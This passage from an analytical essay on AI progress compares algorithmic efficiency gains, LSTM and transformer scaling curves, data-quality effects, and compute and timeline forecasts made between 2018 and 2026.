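| Rotary position encoding instead of the fixed waves of 2017 | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |

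No single change doubled efficiency. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for switching from an LSTM to a transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine may perform worse there than it did in the Model T, which makes the modern engine look more valuable than it is.

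The size of this shortfall is uncertain. For four changes made after 2017, the separate estimates predict a combined gain of 3.55-fold. Curves fitted to many runs give only 1.33-fold, but individual training runs give 2.7-fold. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments with a 50-million-parameter model, three changes together gave a 3.48-fold gain, close to the predicted 3.65-fold. Some improvements therefore combine well, while others partly replace each other.

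### The growing gap between LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs, 2017-style transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes on the same web text. For each type, they fitted a power law to the part of the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−k)

| Model | A | k |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
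| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The transformers have larger exponents, so their loss falls faster as compute grows. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. The ratio of the exponents shows how quickly this advantage grows with the transformer's compute:

advantage ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

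Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. The study's estimate of the gain from switching to transformers is about 77-fold at the typical compute of notable models in 2017.

The two transformer curves are almost parallel, so the changes made after 2017 help by a similar factor at each scale. Changing the optimiser also had little effect on the exponent. The only other scale-dependent change in the study is the Chinchilla correction, which gave more of the compute to training data.

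Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that level of compute, switching from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. In the first version of the study, the total was 6,930-fold and their share was 89%. Both totals are well below the 22,000-fold gain in Ho and colleagues' statistical study.

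### Extending the curves

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. By the 6ND rule, it took at most about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, less than half as much as AlexNet. The 2023 compute figure is about 65,000 times larger, so a small error in an exponent greatly changes the estimated gain. When the researchers varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it.

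The LSTM's exponent is the less reliable of the two measurements. The researchers searched for good learning rates in the same way for both types of model, but they found very little published advice on scaling LSTMs, whereas the field has spent years learning how to scale transformers. Melis and colleagues' retuned LSTMs show how much careful tuning can change the results.

Two details of the set-up may also have held the LSTM back at larger sizes. It had only one layer, because two layers did worse at every size the researchers tried, but in the much larger networks of Jozefowicz and colleagues the two-layer LSTM was better. Training also passed the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer could use up to 128. On the other hand, 128 tokens is far fewer than GPT-3's 2,048, and longer texts would probably have favoured the transformer.

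### Other measurements

Research on speech also supports a difference in exponents between LSTMs and transformers. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained both to predict the next moments of recorded speech, using 23,000 hours of voice commands. The LSTMs did better at small sizes, but their loss fell more slowly with compute, with an exponent of 0.167 compared with 0.197 for the transformers. Halving the part of the loss above the floor would take 64 times as much compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a transformer. By the same calculation as before, the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each tenfold increase in compute, which is slower than Gundlach and colleagues found for text.

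Hestness and colleagues found no design that changed the exponent, but they varied the amount of data rather than compute and did not test transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern for almost every change they tested, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The transformer may be a rare exception.

Statistical studies of published models cannot answer this question. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, and later at 9.6-fold, by assuming a single factor for models of all sizes. If the gain grows with model size, these estimates would average small and large gains together. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60-fold estimate to them, which matches neither figure.) Ho and colleagues also tried formulas with different exponents for different architectures or dates. These predicted the results almost as well as their preferred formula,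 so the data are compatible both with gains that grow with scale and with gains that don't.

Sanderson and colleagues estimated that the transformer improved compute efficiency 20- to 50-fold, based on the translation results in the original paper. The smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, compared with 7.7 × 10^19 for the best earlier model, a factor of 23. The larger one used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and performed about as well as a system that used 1.2 × 10^21, a factor of 52. But that system was an ensemble, so its total was high partly because it included training several networks.

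In their own experiments, they tested smaller changes in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They classify layer normalisation and rotary position encoding as compute-independent, and multi-query attention and sparse attention, which simplify the attention calculation, as compute-dependent.

| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
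| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The supposedly independent gains shrank in the larger model, so they are at best approximately independent. The last two rows are less reliable because both changes ended with a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which by the paper's definition should mean gains of at least 1. The runs were also short, at about a twelfth of the usual number of steps, and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

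### How the reference changes the rate

Gundlach and colleagues use mixture-of-experts transformers to show how the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose a laboratory trains such a model every year with the same method and a growing budget.

Each model uses about half the compute of an ordinary dense transformer. This saving is the same every year, so the rate of progress is zero. Compared with an LSTM, the saving grows by about 63% a year because the transformer's advantage increases with the compute budget. The second comparison therefore shows rapid, steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody invented anything after the first year.

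Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% is how much harder it becomes for someone with an LSTM to keep up, while the zero is how much a laboratory that already uses transformers gains from new ideas.

A single invention whose benefit grows with compute can look like steady progress in statistical studies, because the compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year.

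### The compute needed to find a method

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 methods that later went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open language models of 2024. For each method, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper and noted the total speed of the chips used. The table lists five methods from 2017 to 2020. Tensor parallelism, which Nvidia used in Megatron-LM, splits each layer among several chips.

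| Method | Compute for experiments (FLOP) | Speed of the hardware (10^12 FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| AdamW, 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 |
| GPipe, 2018 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 16,000 |
| Tensor parallelism, 2019 | 7.0 × 10^22 | 64,000 |
| SwiGLU, 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 1,440 |

The transformer's inventors trained each of their models on a single machine with eight GPUs, and training GPT-3 later took about 8,000 times as much compute as all their experiments combined. So the transformer took little compute to find, although much of its value appeared only in larger runs. Researchers did need many chips to test methods for splitting a model across them, and these methods also made further growth in compute possible.

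About half of the 36 methods used no more compute than GPT-2's training run. But the compute used for new methods grew about 2.5-fold a year, so later ones would have been harder to develop with little compute.

These totals leave out failed experiments, earlier research and later tests at larger scale, so they underestimate the compute researchers actually used. They may still be higher than necessary, since researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. But with less compute, researchers could also have missed some good ideas. In Droppo and Elibol's study, someone who tested only the smallest models would have chosen the LSTM.

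### Better text

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments could not measure the benefit of better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10^19 FLOP to train models on different combinations of recipe and text. They tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions because losses on different texts are not comparable.

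At 10^19 FLOP, better text brought a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, text accounts for about two thirds of the combined effect. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on a far larger share of the web and uses a trained classifier to select useful pages. Choosing text this way is part of the human work that Brooks thought Sutton had overlooked.

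Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the gains do not multiply when measured in compute. Together, they raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44-fold.

This result is weak evidence about the period before GPT-3, because the earliest recipe is GPT-2's and the comparison therefore leaves out the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The tests also favour ordinary English web text. The Pile, a broader collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from varied text. They think research on models was valuable mainly because it made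 larger training runs possible, a benefit that a compute-equivalent gain at 10^19 FLOP does not measure.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) made a similar argument a year earlier, but noted signs that new architectures and optimisers were starting to contribute more. Epoch AI now thinks better data may explain most of what earlier studies measured as algorithmic progress, and a few scale-dependent inventions may explain much of the rest.

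### Scale or algorithms

How much credit each factor gets depends on the unit of measurement, even when the data is fixed and only two architectures are compared. The table uses Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves to calculate the loss of an LSTM and a 2017-style transformer at two levels of compute. The higher level is about 50 times the compute of their largest run.

| Model | Loss at 10^16 FLOP | Loss at 10^19 FLOP |
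|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.26 | 4.02 |
| 2017-style transformer | 4.72 | 3.43 |
| Difference | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The transformer's advantage, measured in loss, hardly changes with scale. Switching to the transformer accounts for about 30% of the total fall in loss from 5.26 to 3.43, whether the switch comes before or after the increase in compute.

Measured in compute, the same advantage grows from about 14-fold to about 130-fold, because an LSTM needs so much more compute for each further reduction in loss. On a logarithmic scale, the architecture accounts for 28% of the growth in effective compute with the 14-fold figure and 41% with the 130-fold figure.

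There is therefore no single answer to whether scale or algorithms produced the gains, but the curves suggest when one could replace the other. An LSTM would need about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP to match the larger transformer in the table. That is less than GNMT used in 2016, so a laboratory could have afforded it, although training would have been slow. To match a 2017-style transformer trained with GPT-3's compute, an LSTM would need roughly 4,000 times that compute, or over 10^27 FLOP. This figure is very uncertain, but no laboratory in 2020 could have paid for anything close to it.

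## How did forecasts built on this record turn out?

Forecasters who studied the record up to 2020 were right that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, but they were less successful at predicting what would come next. The largest training runs kept growing, by about fivefold a year for language models, and some benchmark results improved with far less compute than the forecasts implied. Forecasts of when AI might reach human level also used the record, and their results depend heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

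### Extending the 3.4-month trend

In 2018 OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years. New chips designed for AI were expected to deliver more operations per dollar, and researchers could combine different ways of spreading work over many chips. Companies also used most of their neural-network compute to run finished models, so they could redirect or buy much larger fleets of chips for training. OpenAI warned that cost would eventually limit growth, and concluded only that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop soon.

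According to *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), OpenAI's Greg Brockman went further, telling a US House of Representatives hearing that OpenAI expected the trend to last another five years on existing hardware technology.

GPT-3 provides a simple test. It came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, which OpenAI's analysis put at about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP:

31 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 9.1 doublings, or about 560-fold growth

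1.4 × 10^23 × 560 ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP

GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/250 of the forecast. The size of the miss depends on where the trend line starts. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also used a 3.4-month doubling time, but its trend line predicted 20,000 petaflop/s-days for the largest model at GPT-3's release, only 5.5 times the actual figure.

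| Starting point for a 3.4-month doubling | Forecast for May 2020 (FLOP) | Forecast divided by GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, including its simulated games | 7.8 × 10^25 | 250 |
| AlexNet | 6.6 × 10^25 | 210 |
| Trend line of Lohn and Musser | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero, counting only its network updates | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.2 |

AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the two runs behind the 300,000-fold figure, are both about 40 times above Lohn and Musser's line. The line therefore predicts record-setting runs poorly, although Lohn and Musser use it to predict the largest model. The apparent success in the last row is a coincidence, because OpenAI derived the 3.4-month rate from the higher figure for AlphaGo Zero.

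Brockman's forecast failed by a wide margin. Continuing the trend from AlphaGo Zero to mid-2023 would have required a training run of about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP. If training compute had instead grown fivefold a year from GPT-3, it would have reached about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, some 3,000 times less.

### When the money would run out

Carey tried to calculate when the trend would become unaffordable. The calculation has three inputs:

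- Compute for the largest experiments grows tenfold in just under a year, while its price falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment therefore rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
- The largest experiment so far, AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million.
- A technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Google or Amazon. The US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, as it had at the peak of the Manhattan Project.

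From $10 million to $20 billion is a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 powers of ten, so companies would reach their limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. If special hardware made compute another 1,000 times cheaper, the trend could last up to ten years. Carey's formula mistakenly uses the number of years per tenfold increase as the number of tenfold increases per year, but correcting this brings the dates forward by only three to six months.

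Carey presented these dates as upper limits and noted that the trend might stop sooner, which it did. At Carey's rates, the largest experiment of May 2020 would have cost between $200 million and $500 million. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million, less than half of Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero. This was about 1/4,000 of Carey's limit for companies, so the trend did not end because spending reached that limit.

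Lohn and Musser did a similar calculation with 2021 prices. Renting Google's third-generation TPUs cost about $450 per petaflop/s-day at full speed. Their trend line reached just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, which would cost more than $450 million. They also compared later points on the line with famous projects.

| Date on the trend line | Cost of training one model matches |
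|---|---|
| October 2022 | The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) |
| May 2023 | The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) |
| October 2024 | The Apollo programme's peak share of GDP for a year ($450 billion) |
| June 2026 | The entire US GDP |

Even if chips became cheaper, with compute per dollar doubling every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser also expected chips to run short. They estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year, and that by December 2025 a single model on the trend line would need every AI chip in the world for three years. Even with ten times as many chips, that point would come only a year later. They also expected data traffic between chips to become congested as developers split models over more and more of them.

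They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have broken. The slowdown was well under way by then, although they wrote in one passage of their report that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted to GPT-3. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later said that compute for the largest models grew more slowly from the start of the 2020s.

A slower trend still left room for a lot of growth. Lohn and Musser estimated that a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and cost about $200 million. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs would reach that much compute three years after GPT-3. Budgets also rose substantially. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the AI company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third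 quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A full year at that rate would be twice Carey's limit for a company, though the figure covers all of Anthropic's computing rather than a single experiment.

### The price of lower error rates

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues asked how much compute a given improvement in accuracy would need. They collected 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and finding names in text.

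The forecast began with the theoretical minimum compute needed to halve a model's error. Statistical theory suggests that error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times as much data. If a network always has more parameters than examples, it must also grow at least fourfold. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so it rises at least 16-fold (2^4).

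The published results were much worse than this. On ImageNet, a straight line through error and compute on logarithmic axes had a slope of −0.11, so compute grew with about the ninth power of performance:

compute ∝ (1/error)^9

With an exponent of 9, halving the error would take 2^9, or about 500, times as much compute. The 95% interval for the exponent is 7 to 13.9, which corresponds to 130 to 15,000 times as much. Compute here means the operations in one pass through the network. When Thompson and colleagues instead used the total capacity of the hardware during training, the exponent was about 14.

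The paper's cost projections for ImageNet seem to use the higher exponent. Lowering the error from 11.5%, the best result of the time, to 5% would take:

(11.5/5)^14 ≈ 120,000 times as much compute

This agrees with the paper's figure of a 10^5-fold increase, which would raise the cost of a model from about $1 million to $100 billion. With an exponent of 9, the increase would be about 1,800-fold. A different formula, in which compute grows exponentially with performance, fitted the data about equally well and gave a 10^13-fold increase. The largest of these estimates is several billion times the smallest, so the regression provides little information about the actual cost of a 5% error rate.

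The projection also leaves out future improvements in algorithms. When Thompson and colleagues added a time trend, they found that three years of progress had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. This means the compute needed for a given result halved about every 11 months, which falls between Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months and Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of nine. At that rate, better algorithms would provide the whole 10^5-fold gain in 15 years without any growth in compute. Thompson and colleagues doubted that the rate applied to the most accurate models, and suspected that better algorithms required more compute. They did not expect anyone to pay the projected costs, and concluded that progress would stall unless researchers found much more efficient methods.

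Later results suggest that researchers did find methods that need less compute. The best convolutional network of Smith and colleagues reached an ImageNet error of 9.6% in 2023. The formula with the exponent of 14 implies that this would take about 12 times the compute of the 11.5% result. But Smith and colleagues' largest run took 110,000 core-hours on Google's fourth-generation TPU, which is at most 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP at the chip's peak speed. A single training round of Noisy Student, which had set the earlier record, took 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP by the same calculation. However, the newer network was trained on more labelled images, and the formula does not account for that.

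The gap is much wider for object detection, where Thompson and colleagues found an exponent of about 50. The best error on the MS COCO benchmark in their data was 46.7%, and a detector called Co-DETR lowered it to 34% in 2023. Their projections imply that this reduction would take about 3 million times as much compute, or 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which is more than any training run had used.

More compute probably could never have met the 5% error target on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the original validation labels wrong, so a network would have to reproduce many of those mistakes to score 95%.

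### Efficiency rates in timeline models

Some forecasters used the compute trend to estimate when AI might match people. Carey considered the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, which is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP at a median estimate of 10^18 operations a second. The largest experiment would have passed that amount around 2022 on the 3.4-month doubling trend, or in 2025 if compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-3.

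*On AI and Compute* (2019) used a lower estimate of the brain's speed, 10^16 operations a second, which gave a target of about 10^25 FLOP. It forecast a project of that size within five years, even if growth slowed. The forecast was good, since compute growing fivefold a year from GPT-3 would reach that level in 2022.

The same essay discusses a more pessimistic reading by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. People had already seen how much AI improved up to 2018. If that improvement took 300,000 times as much compute, each increase in compute had achieved less than they thought, and progress should slow once compute growth did. Compute growth has since slowed, but AI has kept improving quickly, possibly because later progress depended more on better algorithms, data and training after the main run.

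Later models include algorithmic progress explicitly. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates how much compute it would take, using 2020 methods, to train AI that transforms the economy. It then assumes that better algorithms reduce that amount each year while budgets grow and chips get cheaper. Cotra knew of Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time but assumed a longer one, roughly two to three years, partly because researchers improve faster on a benchmark they can already test than on a task no system can do.

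A simplified version of such a model shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a task would take a billion times GPT-3's compute with 2020 methods. If compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor a, the wait in years is:

9 ÷ (log₁₀ g + log₁₀ a)

The table shows the wait if compute grows fivefold, and the wait if budgets stop rising and cheaper chips only double compute every two years.

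| Efficiency gain | Wait with fivefold growth in compute | Wait with frozen budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 2.5 years | 11 years | 33 years |
| Halving every 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 10 years | 24 years |
| 3-fold a year (Ho and colleagues) | 8 years | 14 years |
| 16-fold a year | 5 years | 7 years |

The rate makes a modest difference when compute grows quickly and a very large one when it doesn't. The last row uses the low end of the 16- to 60-fold range for recent models in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Those figures include training after the main run and describe how fast others can match an existing result, so they are probably too high for a task nobody has achieved.

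A forecaster also has to know which older method a rate of progress is measured against. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that some of the fast progress measured up to 2023 comes from comparing transformers with LSTMs at ever larger scales. If so, a timeline model that starts with the transformers of 2020 and applies the full rate would count that gain twice.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, depends on the division of credit as well as the rate. It attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms, and describes AI systems that speed up this half by doing research. If they made algorithmic progress ten times as fast while compute grew as before, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast:

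0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5

If algorithms contributed only a quarter, it would be 3.25 times as fast. Ho and colleagues attributed roughly that share to algorithms between the recurrent networks of 2012 and GPT-3.

This calculation assumes that researchers can speed up algorithmic progress without more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that drops the assumption:

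software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the assumed exponents, ten times as much labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast, and making it ten times as fast also requires ten times as much research compute. Tadepalli argues that the main conclusion does not depend on these exponents.

### Evidence from 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan had led OpenAI's work on scaling laws in 2020. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest of them could still have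 used more.

This figure is surprisingly low, because fivefold growth a year from GPT-3 would put the largest runs of mid-2026 at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, at least 50 times as much. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so estimates of growth since 2020 may also need correcting.

The statement is good evidence about recent Claude models, because Anthropic knows how much compute they used. It is weak evidence about 2012 to 2020, when training compute grew 660,000-fold. If a company makes its methods ten times as efficient and doubles the compute per model, algorithms account for 77% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If it instead increases compute a thousandfold, they account for 25%. The shares can therefore change even if compute remains just as useful. Kaplan also described compute as perhaps the most important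 resource for AI research, so some of the recent algorithmic progress presumably depended on it.

The other new evidence is the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own computer code, which OpenAI published in November 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under a power law, steady growth in compute should make the yearly fall smaller over time, so it cannot explain this acceleration.

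The cause could have been algorithms, compute or both. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and used a backlog of available compute. The losses were published without training compute figures, so we cannot use them to separate these causes. The measurement is also in doubt because OpenAI's sample of code is small and a change in how its models split text into tokens may have affected the results, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

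Loss also doesn't reflect much of the recent progress. By Mowshowitz's reading, it hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. GPT-3 had no such stage, so its improvement over earlier language models had to come from the main training run, where model size, the amount of text and compute all increased together.
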